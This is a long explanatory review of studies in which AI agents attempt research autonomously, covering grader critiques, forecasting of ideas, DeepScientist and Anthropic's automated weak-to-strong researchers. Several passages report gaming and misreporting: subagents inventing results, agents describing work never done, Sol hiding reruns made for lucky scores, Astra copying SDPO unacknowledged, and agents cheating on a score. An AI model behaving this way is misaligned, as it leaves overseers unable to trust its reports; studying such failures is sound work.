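David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute, who reviewed the personas paper, called its experiments and methods "bizarre". The agent had picked five traits, such as formal and cheerful, for no stated reason, and its results did not hold when it expanded the set to ten. It trained the model on text typical of a trait, then measured that trait mainly by counting words from a fixed list, so a high score might mean only that the model had learned the vocabulary. The paper also acknowledged that changing the weights works no better than the existing method of adjusting the model's internal activity while it runs, which left Africa unsure what the new approach was for.

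Nguyen's main objection to the other paper was that it relied on a "proof by example" fallacy. The agent had tried a handful of signals from inside the model, found that none revealed a harmful shift, and concluded that no such signal exists. It then recommended a detector that uses only the model's predictions. Nguyen recognised this detector as either an existing method or part of another. It scored 0.76 on artificial shifts but only 0.60 on real ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

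Both papers contained small insights, by the definition used here, but these didn't answer the questions the agents were given. In Nguyen's experience, the signals the agent had tried don't work, so the narrow version of its finding was probably right and might have saved somebody time. Africa picked out a result about emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of harmful answers makes it behave badly in unrelated situations. The agent found that training on the style of such answers alone did not have this effect, and Africa knew of no published paper showing that.

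### How one run ended in a negative claim

The agent working on tables started with the ambitious version of its task, a detector that exploits the model's internal workings. It considered six approaches and rejected them all within fourteen hours, after quick experiments on datasets whose shifts it had created artificially. More than a hundred hours remained before the original deadline, but it never looked for a seventh approach or tested any of the six more rigorously. Instead, it changed the goal and began writing a paper arguing that no detector of the requested kind could exist.

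The agent worked diligently toward this weaker goal. When four rented machines kept crashing, it traced the crashes to a missing directory and fixed the problem. It put its draft through ten rounds of AI review and revision, and each round ended in a "Weak Reject". A repeat of the experiment on a second model seemed to overturn the negative finding, but the agent checked the statistics and found an error. It declared itself finished with three and a half hours left, received the extra day, and submitted its final version with 59% of its model budget unspent.

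Small tests make this pattern likely. Suppose one of six ideas works, and a quick test would detect a working idea 40% of the time. The agent will discard the good idea 60% of the time, and will then have six failures that seem to support a general negative claim. A larger test that detects a working idea 90% of the time would cut the chance of discarding the good idea to 10%. Kirgis and colleagues add that the agents always began with their most ambitious and novel hypothesis, so rejecting ideas too early tended to leave them with the weakest one. If Nguyen is right about the signals, the early rejections in this run may have been correct. The agent's mistake would then be generalising from them and not looking for anything better.

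The personas agent, which had stopped exploring after five hours, followed the same pattern. It dropped its main positive claim, that traits carry over to behaviours it had not trained for, after one early test found no effect. It then used much more compute to confirm the negative result on models of several sizes. When a reviewer demanded stronger experiments, it tested a rival method with an equal training budget, and the comparison overturned the paper's headline claim. In the extra day, it spent nine hours testing a new method, which also failed.

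### Five ways the agents fell short

Kirgis and colleagues read the logs of both runs and identified five recurring failures.

1. The agents misjudged what publishable research requires.
2. When a hypothesis failed, they did not find a creative way to redesign the experiment or reframe the question.
3. They did not backtrack effectively. They reran experiments and added checks, but neither started the project over, although both could have given the question to a subagent that knew nothing of the failed attempts.
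4. They managed their resources poorly. Both spent less than half of their model budget, and one declared the project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again.
5. They drifted away from their instructions. Both acknowledged the rules on exploration early in the run and later ignored them, and only one used its paid review.

The study's authors disagree about what caused the second failure. Some attribute it to a lack of creativity, others to faulty reasoning or an inability to let go of a belief once formed. The behaviour in the logs is better established than any of these explanations.

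The first failure probably did the most damage, because an agent that thinks its paper is nearly good enough has no reason to start again. The agents had the review form and knew graders would apply it, but they did not act as if they understood how much evidence it calls for. They relied on small hand-made or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as substantial findings. The main text of the personas paper had no plots of its results, while the human paper on the same question had 15. The personas paper cited 16 works, compared with 52 in the human paper, and the paper on tables cited 36, compared with 69 in its human counterpart. More citations would not have made either paper good enough, but these gaps suggest that the agents didn't know how much comparison with earlier work a specialist expects.

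Their own reviewer was also too lenient. It mostly returned "Weak Reject" for papers that the human graders scored as a clear reject and a strong reject. That verdict suggests another round of revision, when a "Strong Reject" would have suggested a different project. Both agents also gave too much weight to the Stanford reviewer, which was as lenient here as it was with FARS. It had recommended accepting early drafts, and the agents cited this in their final reports even though the other tools were much harsher.

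A stronger model showed the same poor judgment. After the pilot runs, Kirgis and colleagues gave the logs to Claude Fable 5 and asked it to improve the scaffold. It made sweeping changes based on a single example and replaced one rule of thumb with another without addressing the underlying problems.

### Finding faults without fixing them

In about fifteen rounds of revision, the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it found most of the problems that the human graders later considered decisive.

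| Human grader | Agent's own final review |
|---|---|
| A few failed signals do not show that no signal works | "a null over six hand-designed statistics does not establish no advantage" |
| The recommended detector repeats earlier work | The method is "off-the-shelf" and mostly confirms what people already believed |
| The traits look hand-picked | The traits are "hand-picked" and make the easiest possible case |
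| Counting typical words is a circular measure | A fixed word list may measure the topic instead of the trait |
| The hedging hides what the agent did | "a 40-line hedged block that argues with hypothetical reviewers" |

The agents responded to the reviews by adding caveats. Kirgis and colleagues attribute this partly to how the reviews listed the fatal problems alongside many minor ones, all of which the agents gave similar weight.

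Adding a caveat is also the easiest way to answer almost any criticism. To address the objection in the first row of the table, the agent could have looked for a theoretical reason why no signal can work, or designed a much stronger test, but either might have taken days and failed. It could also have narrowed the claim to the six statistics it had tried, which takes a minute and makes the sentence true. On the review form, this improves the paper's soundness but lowers its significance. An agent that does this for every objection ends up with a paper that is hard to fault but gives people little reason to read it. Africa noticed this during the run, writing in a progress report that the hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one". Nguyen praised the paper on tables for its honesty about its limitations but still gave it the lowest possible grade.

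Kirgis and colleagues use the term "generator-verifier gap" for an agent's ability to criticise work better than it can improve it. This gap could help developers, who might train agents to satisfy a reliable critic. But the two runs can't establish that the critic is reliable, because both papers deserved rejection and a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as accurate. Giving the same reviewer the human authors' papers on the two questions would have been a useful check.

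Other evidence from 2026 suggests that language models are much better at finding errors in research than at judging the worth of an idea. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, measured the share of errors that automated checkers find in policy evaluation papers. It rose from around 30% with the first reasoning models to 99% eighteen months later, with the best model in July 2026, though this figure does not account for false alarms. Evans (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, collected ratings from 6,749 scientists of AI-generated ideas based on their own papers, and automated evaluators agreed only weakly with them. An agent trained to satisfy a critic that is much better at finding errors than at judging worth would probably learn to write more papers like these two. A model that Evans trained on the scientists'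 ratings did considerably better than the standard evaluators, so developers may be able to teach some of the missing judgment.

### What the agents did well

The agents did all the engineering almost unaided. They ran hundreds of experiments over hundreds of hours of processor time, collected reviews by email, and typeset complete papers. They overcame every technical obstacle except the bug in OpenClaw. This is a clear advance on a test from January 2026. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts to have agents produce a machine-learning paper, three of which failed while the agents were implementing or evaluating their ideas.

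Both graders were also impressed by the agents' reading of the literature. They found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to the ones they had started with themselves.

The team found no significant reward hacking in the code or the logs. The agents began with marketable claims and gave them up when the evidence went against them, the opposite of what happened in the finance papers. In five cases a subagent invented or misrepresented a result, but the main agent had been told to double-check subagents' work and caught every case before the final draft. Some collaborators thought that settling early for a negative result was a kind of reward hacking, since it satisfies the demand for a paper with little effort. The team's definition excludes this because it covers only papers that win a high score for an attractive claim the evidence doesn't support.

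### How much two papers can show

Two papers are too few to estimate how often agents fail at this kind of work. If agents could produce an acceptable paper on 30% of such questions, two failures in a row would still happen about half the time (0.7² = 0.49). The detailed reviews and logs partly make up for the small sample, because they show agents failing in similar ways on unrelated questions. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that the results may not apply to other kinds of research, such as incremental questions that need less creativity.

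The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already chosen their own way of answering the questions. They were also co-authors of the evaluation, and one of them belonged to the core team that designed it. This gives some reason to expect bias, since the scientists in the study by Evans favoured ideas that resembled their own. In a note attached to the review, Africa complained that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper", which no blind reviewer could have written. Still, most of the specific criticisms don't depend on who made them. For example, six failures do not prove a general impossibility, and the agent's own reviewer, which had never seen the human papers, made the same criticism. A preference for their own approach might have lowered a score from 3 to 2, but it is unlikely to explain the whole gap between the scores and an acceptance.

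Kapoor and Narayanan also acknowledge that their well-known doubts that AI systems will soon improve themselves at a runaway pace could have biased the study's design and interpretation. They recruited collaborators with other views and published reviews and logs so that others could check the work. But one of the two human papers was still private when the study came out, so the team withheld the detailed logs and the agent's paper for that question.

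The scaffold is a more serious worry. Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese version of a *Nature* news story, reports that Cong Lu, who helped create The AI Scientist, thinks the system had too few guardrails and that a more restrictive one would easily have solved some of its problems. This is convincing for failures that software can prevent, for example by rejecting a ten-page paper or keeping an agent exploring until the 48 hours are up. It is harder to see what rule would make an agent recognize that its five traits are arbitrary. The bug in OpenClaw may also have affected the results, because each crash erased some of the agent's accumulated context. There were 14 crashes in the run on tables and five in the other. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that this mattered, since the two papers had similar faults, but the run with more crashes received the lower grade.

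To test whether the OpenClaw scaffold had caused the failures, the team repeated the question about tables with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's scaffold for its own models. The agent again ran underpowered experiments, made no novel contribution, and reported a negative finding. It did find and use a dataset with a real shift, whereas the first agent had mostly avoided such datasets. The repeated failures make it much less likely that OpenClaw was the cause, although the team spent less effort adapting the second scaffold and reports no grades from the human authors for this run.

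The rerun also weakens the team's reply to another possible objection, that six days and $3,000 are too little for a question that took people months. Kirgis and colleagues answer that the agents left most of the money unspent. GPT-5.6 Sol, however, used up its $3,000 in just over two days, spending most of it on testing hypotheses and leaving only a few hundred dollars for writing. The team calls this poor budgeting, but more money might have helped this agent.

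The agents were also required to write a paper even if they had no good result. The team concedes that this may have encouraged the negative papers, but argues that a human researcher would have changed course much earlier, while there was still time. Both points can be true, and another run in which the agent may report that it has nothing worth publishing would help show how much each matters. That option would also be useful in practice, because a laboratory would rather get a short note about six failed ideas than nine pages defending them.

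Some people also doubt that this kind of research matters much for progress in AI, since agents already do well when a fixed score measures success. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that the slowest part of a process limits the speed of the whole. If agents did half of the work a hundred times faster and the other half took as long as before, research would go only about twice as fast, though nobody knows the real proportions.

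### What the collaborators expected

Before the main runs, twelve collaborators forecast what agents could do as of June 2026. They knew the scaffold but had not been given the research questions.

| | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The authors rate the paper a weak accept or better | 30% (median) | Neither paper |
| The agent gives a novel, defensible answer or impresses the grader | 60% (median) | Minor findings only |
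| It takes shortcuts that a skilled researcher would not | 10 of 12 said yes | Yes |
| Its final self-review is less critical than the human review | 6 of 12 said yes | Yes |
| It gets stuck in a loop of errors it cannot resolve | 9 expected this | No |
| It reports results selectively | 7 expected this | The team found no sign of it |
| The paper has obvious formatting faults | 7 expected this | Yes, both were too long |

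The twelve forecasters were, as a group, too pessimistic about engineering and honesty and somewhat too optimistic about the research. Seven correctly named creativity and judgment as the most likely cause of failure. Individual forecasts varied widely, with one person giving a 95% chance of a weak accept or better and two giving 10% or less. Two of the forecasters, Africa and Konstantinos Voudouris, later graded the personas paper, so the forecasts and outcomes are not fully independent.

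### Tests on later models

Kirgis and colleagues planned to repeat the evaluation with more papers and newer models, including Opus 5 and Fable 5, but they appear not to have published any results from those runs by early December 2026. Their findings therefore describe two models from the summer of 2026. Two related studies from October give some idea of whether the problems persisted.

*Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026) reports a similar but larger test. Scientists at US national laboratories each supplied an unpublished idea for following up one of their own papers, with a list of conditions that any answer had to meet. Setting the conditions in advance leaves less room for a grader's preferences. Nine agents wrote 15 papers each, in fields such as plasma physics and materials science, and none of the 135 papers met all the conditions. 114 of them (84%) failed an integrity check, most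 often because a paper described work the agent had never done or gave numbers that its own records contradicted. Evidently, the honesty that Kirgis and his co-authors observed can't be relied on, and their instruction to double-check every subagent may have contributed to it.

The research organisation Epoch AI asked agents to invent a training method as good as SDPO, a method people had recently published in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, report that GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 each received 3,000 hours of processor time and had not seen the SDPO paper. Sol achieved 15% of SDPO's improvement after an adjustment for its slower training, apparently by adapting known techniques. Fable 5 achieved none, though Anthropic had limited its abilities in advanced AI research, which may have held it back. Both models repeated nearly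 identical training runs in the hope of a lucky score, and their transcripts show that they knew this would inflate the results. Sol did not mention the reruns in its write-up.

The same model had behaved well in the shadow evaluation, where it registered its hypotheses in advance and reported a negative finding. One run of each kind is weak evidence, but a difference between the tasks may explain the contrast. In Epoch AI's test, the agent had to beat a target number, and luck could improve its result. In the shadow evaluation, it had to convince a reviewer who was looking for weak arguments, and it was allowed to conclude that it had failed.

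Epoch AI also tested GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, newer models that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. Astra got the best score of any model by partly rebuilding SDPO without saying so, but still fell short of the original. Fable 5.1 started to implement SDPO but gave up after several negative experiments, even though the method was already known to work. The ideas that agents dropped quickly in the shadow evaluation, by contrast, may have been bad ones.

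Agents do better on shorter tasks. In November 2026, OpenAI said that its agents complete 46% of two- to four-hour research tasks without human help (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). A task of that length usually leaves little time to pursue the wrong idea, and someone else has normally already decided that it is worth doing. The agents in the shadow evaluations did not have to make that decision either, because the human authors had chosen both questions. Kapoor told *Nature* that the study did not assess this part of research taste.

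## Agents that choose their own research question

In an October 2026 experiment, Fujimura described a broad area to a coding agent in one or two sentences, let it write and select its own research questions, and reported all five runs.

The agent was Codex, running gpt-6.1-sol. Another model criticised its shortlist of questions, and Claude Opus 5.5 reran each finished study from its files and reviewed the draft. Under the agent's instructions, no human would specify the content, and the agent had to submit negative results as they were. The instructions named no field or topic but suggested societal problems that could be studied with open data.

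### How a sentence changed the subject

Fujimura developed the system over 13 runs, changing the instructions as he went, and added that suggestion after the tenth. The table shows four of these runs.

| Area in the instructions | Model | Candidate questions | Study the agent chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science, with "AI-era problems" welcome | Claude Opus 5.5 | 9 of 16 about AI or tools for AI agents | Silent errors in the tools coding agents use to edit files |
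| Computer science, for readers who are future research agents | Claude Opus 5.5 | 16 of 19 about AI behaviour or research practice | Whether agents check less when results support their hypothesis |
| Computer science, for researchers and practitioners in the field | gpt-6.1-sol | 11 of 15 about computer systems, none about AI | Ranking results in document retrieval |
| No field, with a hint about societal problems and open data | gpt-6.1-sol | 14 of 15 about societal problems | Monitoring PFAS chemicals in drinking water |

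These were not controlled comparisons, because Fujimura also changed other instructions and sometimes the model. But another run, between the last two in the table, makes the effect of the area more believable. It used the same model and area as the document-retrieval run, and seven of its candidates matched ones from that run, even though the agent could not see the earlier candidates. After the hint about societal problems, no candidate matched any from either run.

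The agent may also have picked up topics from instructions that weren't about the subject. In the same in-between run, the instructions limited the agent's storage and computing, and 7 of the 15 candidates concerned compression, storage, caching or removing duplicate data. Fujimura then told the agent not to derive topics from its working conditions. An agent that seems to have chosen its own subject may therefore have taken it from its instructions, and readers need to see those instructions before they credit the agent with the choice.

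### From an area to a question

Within the area, the agent followed a written procedure of about 2,400 words.

1. It writes down the first three questions that come to mind and may give them no more than 2 out of 5 for non-obviousness.
2. It lists at least six technologies that became possible around 2024 or later. For each, it looks for people outside computer science who could not make some judgment without it. From these gaps it writes at least twelve questions.
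3. It puts every question through six checks. For example, it discards or revises a question if the answer follows from definitions, if the study would work just as well without the new technology, or if no public data could confirm the result.
4. It searches for earlier work on the best five, tries out the best three on a small scale, and scores every candidate from 1 to 5 on seven qualities.
5. It sends the best five to the other model for criticism, without revealing its scores, and decides which points to accept.
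6. It picks the question with the highest total for impact, novelty, non-obviousness, generality and unpredictability.

The checks and scores are the model's own judgments, and no software enforces them. The criticism never changed which question the agent picked, but it improved the studies. In one run, the agent had planned to calibrate and test a method on the same computer-classified map, so errors in the map would have affected both steps. After the criticism, it used farmers' declarations of their crops.

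The agent wrote 77 candidate questions over the five runs, all about society or the environment. Even so, it kept returning to the same material. A set of satellite embeddings called AlphaEarth (lists of numbers that summarise a year of satellite data for each piece of land) appeared in its list of technologies every time. Four of the five final studies used such embeddings:

- *Tree cover.* The agent tested ways of correcting the embeddings so that they would reveal one-year gains and losses in the United States. The corrections did not consistently help.
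- *Swiss crops.* Returning to the same sites gave better estimates of how crop diversity was changing than sampling new ones, but predicting no change at all was better still.
- *Small wetlands.* Embeddings recovered more small wetlands than seasonal satellite images in the planned test, but the gain did not transfer reliably between mapping projects.
- *Wetland water patterns.* The agent could not establish that embeddings helped to match similar wetlands.

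The fifth study examined how much can be inferred about the chance of high temperatures at several places at once from the published chance at each place. Those figures alone leave a wide range of possible values.

### Near workshop level

Two models that took no part in the research, Gemini 4 Argon and Muse Wonder, each reviewed all five final papers twice. They could search the web but did not have the code or data. Gemini's scores averaged 5.4 out of 10, and it rated all five papers good enough for a workshop that accepts about 70% of submissions. Muse's scores averaged 4.1, and only three of its ten reviews rated the paper clearly good enough for a workshop. The other seven rated it borderline. Neither model rated any paper clearly good enough for a main conference.

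Both reviewers scored correctness highest (4.4 and 3.8 out of 5) and gave lower scores for novelty (3.0 and 2.2) and generality (2.6 and 2.0). Nobody has calibrated these reviewers against human decisions, and people who could see the files scored the FARS papers almost two points lower than an automated reviewer did. The assessment "near workshop level" may therefore be too high.

The marks for novelty and generality were low even though the agent had selected its questions partly for these qualities. It had also selected for unpredictability, yet 19 of the 20 reviews described the main answer as partly predictable from the design. The model may overrate its own ideas, or the requirements for new technology, open data and a checkable answer may have removed the more interesting candidates. In one run, for example, the agent dropped its second-highest-scoring question, whether sound-separation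 software preserves faint bird calls, because it could not get the software. Experts could help distinguish these explanations by rating all 77 candidates without knowing which ones the agent chose.

### Ideas that looked better on paper

Experts have rated AI-generated ideas in this way before, and the results at first seemed very favourable to AI. For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Si, Yang and Hashimoto recruited more than 100 researchers in natural language processing. Forty-nine of them each wrote a proposal for a new way of prompting language models, and a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote proposals on the same topics. A language model then rewrote all the proposals in the same style, and 79 reviewers scored them without knowing which ones the AI had written.

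The reviewers gave the AI ideas 5.64 out of 10 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84, a statistically significant difference. The overall scores, 4.85 and 4.68, did not differ significantly. The human participants probably did not submit their best ideas, since most thought of one on the spot and, on average, placed it around the top 43% of their past ideas. Reviewers also agreed only 56% of the time about which ideas belonged at the top or bottom, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

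In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had 43 researchers carry out ideas from the first study, because a proposal can seem novel and still fail. They randomly assigned each researcher a human or an AI idea within the researcher's preferred topics. The researchers could change experimental details but not the core method. They spent 103 hours on average, and each wrote a short paper. Then 58 reviewers scored the papers and code without knowing where the ideas came from.

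| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas on all four measures before the experiments and lower on all four afterwards. Their scores fell significantly more on every measure, which is the study's solid result. The reversal is less certain. The human ideas' final lead is significant on most measures if each of the 181 reviews counts separately, but not if each idea counts once. Counting each idea once is the better method, because reviews of the same project are not independent.

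Poor execution is unlikely to explain the drop. People spent somewhat less time on the AI ideas (94 hours against 113), but reviewers rated the code equally good and the work equally faithful to the proposals. Some AI ideas were impractical. One proposed asking native speakers and cultural experts to judge a model's answers, and a reviewer had called this a possible major contribution. The person carrying it out used a language model as the judge instead, to save time and money, and a reviewer then criticised that choice. The result holds when the six ideas with changes like this are removed.

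A better explanation is that the first reviewers often assumed the method would work. When Si and colleagues compared the comments, they found that reviewers of the finished projects paid much more attention to measured performance, missing comparisons and cost. The selection of the AI ideas may also have contributed. A model or one of the researchers had picked them from a much larger pool for how good they looked on paper, which favours ideas that look better than they are.

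Both studies cover only prompting methods and a model from 2024, so the size of the drop may not apply to current systems. The warning about judging proposals still applies, because scores before and after the experiments were only weakly correlated in most cases.

### Forecasting which idea will work

Models can learn to forecast better than these reviewers did, at least for some narrow choices. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) collected pairs of competing methods from conference papers, removed the results, and trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs to predict which method had won on more benchmarks. They tested it on 1,585 pairs that each included a method published after the model's knowledge cutoff. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan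 (2026) trained a much smaller model on pairs from public leaderboards.

| Test | Trained model | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues, all 1,585 pairs | 77.0% | 51.4% for GPT-4.1 without training |
| Wen and colleagues, 45 difficult pairs on language | 64.4% | 48.9% for the majority vote of five experts |
| Wen and colleagues, 33 pairs with unpublished ideas | 63.6% | No human comparison |
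| Mule and colleagues, 869 pairs on language | 77.1% | 61.1% for GPT-5 |
| Mule and colleagues, 705 pairs from other fields | 45.7% | 46.0% for GPT-5 |

Both teams showed the models each pair twice, in opposite orders, and counted an answer as wrong if it changed with the order. Random answers are therefore right only 25% of the time, while a model that chooses arbitrarily but gives the same answer in both orders is right 50% of the time. The experts answered each pair once, so guessing would give them 50%, which if anything puts the model at a disadvantage.

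The result for the experts is striking, but it comes from only 45 pairs, of which the model got 29 right and the experts 22, and each person spent about nine minutes on a pair. The test on unpublished ideas, which matters most for automated research, is smaller still. The model had to predict whether each of 33 ideas from the study by Si and colleagues would beat a standard method, and it was right on 21. Flipping a coin once per idea would do at least as well about 8% of the time. Training on language research also seems to transfer poorly to other fields, where the small model did no better than GPT-5 and the best of its variants reached only 49%.

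Experience with the particular system may matter more than general ability. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gathered 2,653 experiments on training and running language models, which used almost 172,000 hours of processor time. They had Claude Opus 5 rank untested changes by how much each would help. For one small model, its rankings had a correlation of about 0.61 with the real results, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no relationship. The correlation rose to 0.65 when Claude had much more time to reason, and to about 0.89 when it had records of past experiments on the same system. Across 13 language models, the weakest with the records ranked changes better than the strongest without them.

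In these studies, the question and the measure of success were already fixed. Choosing between proposals with different aims is closer to choosing a question, and the models did much worse at it. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton had ten AI safety researchers score proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. At first, one researcher's preference matched another's only 53% of the time. The team then had the researchers discuss their disagreements in pairs, and kept 92 comparisons in which a researcher was very confident and saw a large difference between the proposals. Other researchers agreed with those preferences 77% of the time, while the models agreed about 41% to 60% of the time, with Claude Fable 5 the best. One recurring mistake was to favour proposals that closely answered the question they were written in response to, even though the models had been told not to focus on this.

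This shows that models do not share these researchers' preferences, but it does not show that the preferences are right. Nobody carried out the proposals, and work by Si and colleagues gives good reason to doubt that experts' opinions of a proposal predict well how the research will turn out.

### DeepScientist: from 4,879 ideas to 21

An agent that cannot tell which ideas are good can still test many of them. Weng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *DeepScientist*, gave their system three published methods to beat. A language model gave each new idea three scores from 0 to 100, for usefulness (u), quality (q) and the value of exploring it (e). The system then tested the idea with the highest value of

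w_u·u + w_q·q + κ·e

where w_u, w_q and κ are weights that the developers set. A larger κ makes the system try more uncertain ideas. It stored every result, including failures, and used them when proposing new ideas.

| Task | Ideas proposed | Ideas tested | Ideas that beat the published method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting AI-written text | 2,472 | 600 | 7 |
| Finding which agent caused a group of agents to fail | 1,077 | 196 | 12 |
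| Making a language model generate text faster | 1,330 | 312 | 2 |
| Total | 4,879 | 1,108 | 21 |

The work took more than 20,000 hours of processor time, or roughly 950 hours per success. The successes differed greatly in size. On one test set, accuracy in finding the responsible agent rose from 16.7% to 47.5%. Text generation became only 1.9% faster, and that gain could be partly luck because it was the best of 312 attempts.

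About 2% of the tested ideas worked. Experts examined 300 of the failures and found that around 60% had ended early because of coding errors, so the ideas that failed were not necessarily bad. A system that writes better code could get more successes from the same ideas.

Choosing ideas by the model's scores seems to have helped. When Weng and colleagues instead tested 100 randomly chosen ideas per task, the success rate was effectively zero. This is weak evidence for text generation, because 100 tests at the system's usual success rate would produce no successes about half the time. On the task of finding the responsible agent, that would happen only about 0.2% of the time, so the selection almost certainly did better than random choice there.

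### Judgment or many attempts

Researchers disagree about how much an agent's lack of research taste will hold it back. Fujimura concludes that these agents now most need to improve at forming questions that matter. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) suggests that agents might make up for poor taste by trying a very large number of ideas. If experiments take few resources, agents might find by trial and error what a person with excellent judgment would have tried first, or succeed in directions that such a person would have abandoned.

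When a score measures success, an agent can partly make up for weaker judgment by running more tests. At DeepScientist's average success rate, an agent needs about 157 tests, or roughly 2,800 hours of processor time, for a 95% chance of at least one success. If better judgment doubled the success rate, about 78 tests would be enough. The extra tests may cost less than an expert's time when the work involves a small program, but not when it involves training a very large model or developing a drug. Weng and colleagues think people should keep leading the choice of ideas in such fields.

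Anthropic reported that Claude made more than 150 attempts at reducing deception in a small model, and that its best method scored 20% better than the best proposal from 28 human safety researchers. But the humans had at most eight hours and could not revise their methods after seeing results. The comparison is therefore better evidence of the value of repeated testing than of who had the better ideas.

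Making more attempts helps only if the attempts differ. Si and colleagues (2024) had a language model generate 4,000 ideas per topic while showing it the titles of its earlier ideas, much as The AI Scientist used its archive, but only about 200 of the 4,000 were distinct. Anthropic found that giving parallel agents different starting points reduces this repetition.

A larger difficulty is that an experiment can show whether a method works but not whether the question was worth asking. Fujimura's agent could measure its error on Swiss crops, but it could not measure whether anyone needed the answer. Trial and error can replace judgment about methods much more easily than judgment about questions, unless people find a way to score questions too.

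Human judgment may also be worse than its defenders assume. The experts in the forecasting study did no better than chance, and the safety researchers barely agreed with one another before discussion. On the other hand, the human ideas in the execution study were about as effective as reviewers had expected, while the AI ideas fell well short of expectations. This is some evidence that experienced researchers filter out unworkable ideas before writing them down.

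A direct test would give the same agent questions from experienced researchers, from a language model, and from a random draw of the model's candidates. Experts would judge the finished work without knowing where the questions came from, and a second measure would be other researchers' later use of the findings. The results would favour judgment if the human questions led to better work and kept their lead as the agent received more attempts per question. They would favour volume if the lead disappeared with more attempts and the findings held up on new data. Fujimura plans a human evaluation of his five papers, but it could address this dispute only if the reviewers also saw the same agent's papers on questions that people chose.

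## Anthropic's automated alignment researchers: progress measured by one score

In April 2026, Anthropic published an experiment in which trial and error had a good chance of working, because people had chosen the question and the measure of success before the AI agents started. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues describe nine agents that spent a total of 800 hours on a problem in AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to do what people intend. The agents came close to the maximum score, but they also cheated in ways none of the researchers had predicted.

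### A strong student with a weak teacher

People train AI systems partly by labelling which answers are right. This becomes difficult once a system can answer more accurately than its supervisors, because their labels will contain mistakes that the system could have avoided. Burns and colleagues studied a small-scale version of this problem in 2023, called weak-to-strong supervision. A small language model, the teacher, labels a set of examples, and a larger model, the student, trains on those labels without ever seeing the correct ones. With a good training method, the student uses what it learned in earlier training and outperforms the teacher, instead of copying the teacher's mistakes as it would with a poor method.

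The score, called performance gap recovered (PGR), compares the student's accuracy with the teacher's and with a ceiling, the accuracy that the strong model reaches when it trains on correct labels.

PGR = (student − weak teacher) / (ceiling − weak teacher)

If the teacher gets 60% of the test questions right, the ceiling is 80% and the student gets 75%, the PGR is (75 − 60)/(80 − 60) = 0.75, so the student has recovered three-quarters of the gap. A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher, and a negative PGR means it is worse. When the gap is smaller, the same difference in PGR reflects a smaller difference in accuracy. In this example, one percentage point of accuracy changes the PGR by 0.05, but if the ceiling were 65%, it would change the PGR by 0.2.

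Calculating a PGR requires knowing the correct answers, even though the student doesn't train on them. Wen and colleagues therefore used three tasks with known answers: judging which of two chat replies people prefer, whether a solution to a math problem is correct, and whether a program is correct. The teacher had about half a billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and the student had about four billion. Each training run took less than two hours, so the agents could try many ideas.

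### 0.97 against 0.23

Two of the human researchers first spent seven days on the chat task, tuning four methods from earlier papers. Their best PGR was 0.23. The agents, nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, reached 0.97 within five days. Each agent had its own workspace and could read the others' findings on a shared forum. It could also submit predictions to a remote service that returned their PGR. The run cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

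The comparison favors the agents. Two people working eight-hour days for seven days would put in 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' total, and they tuned existing methods while the agents were free to invent new ones. The agents could also submit predictions as often as they liked, so they chose their best method partly by its score on the questions that produced the 0.97. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this in effect turned the test set into a validation set, which researchers use to choose between methods. The figure would probably be lower on fresh chat data, though it would have to fall a long way to reach 0.23.

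### How much direction the agents needed

Wen and colleagues gave each of the nine agents a different, deliberately vague starting point. One was to use tools for looking inside the model, and another was to give some training examples more weight than others. A second team of nine agents, given no starting points, progressed more slowly and finished with a lower score, although Anthropic reports that this score was still almost three times the human baseline.

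The undirected agents did worse, apparently, because they soon all worked on much the same thing. To measure this, the researchers had Claude sort every idea into one of eleven families, such as filtering the data or self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. They then calculated the Shannon entropy of the agents' choices at each moment:

H = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i

where p_i is the share of agents working on family i. If nine agents work on nine different families, H is log₂ 9, or about 3.2 bits. If six of them work on self-training and the other three share one alternative, it is about 0.9, and if they all choose the same family it is 0. Entropy fell quickly in the undirected team and held up in the directed one.

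More detailed direction made the results much worse. During development, the team had Claude write a large pool of specific research ideas for the agents to carry out. Many of the ideas again concerned self-training, and many that sounded principled failed when an agent tried them, as the AI-written proposals did in the study by Si and colleagues. An agent that had committed to such an idea kept spending time on it even after the early results were poor.

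Agents also did worse with a fixed workflow than with none. The workflow required them to propose an idea, write a plan, write the code, run a small test and then train in full. When an idea depended on an assumption that a quick experiment could check, agents without a workflow tended to run that experiment first, whereas the workflow led agents on to full training.

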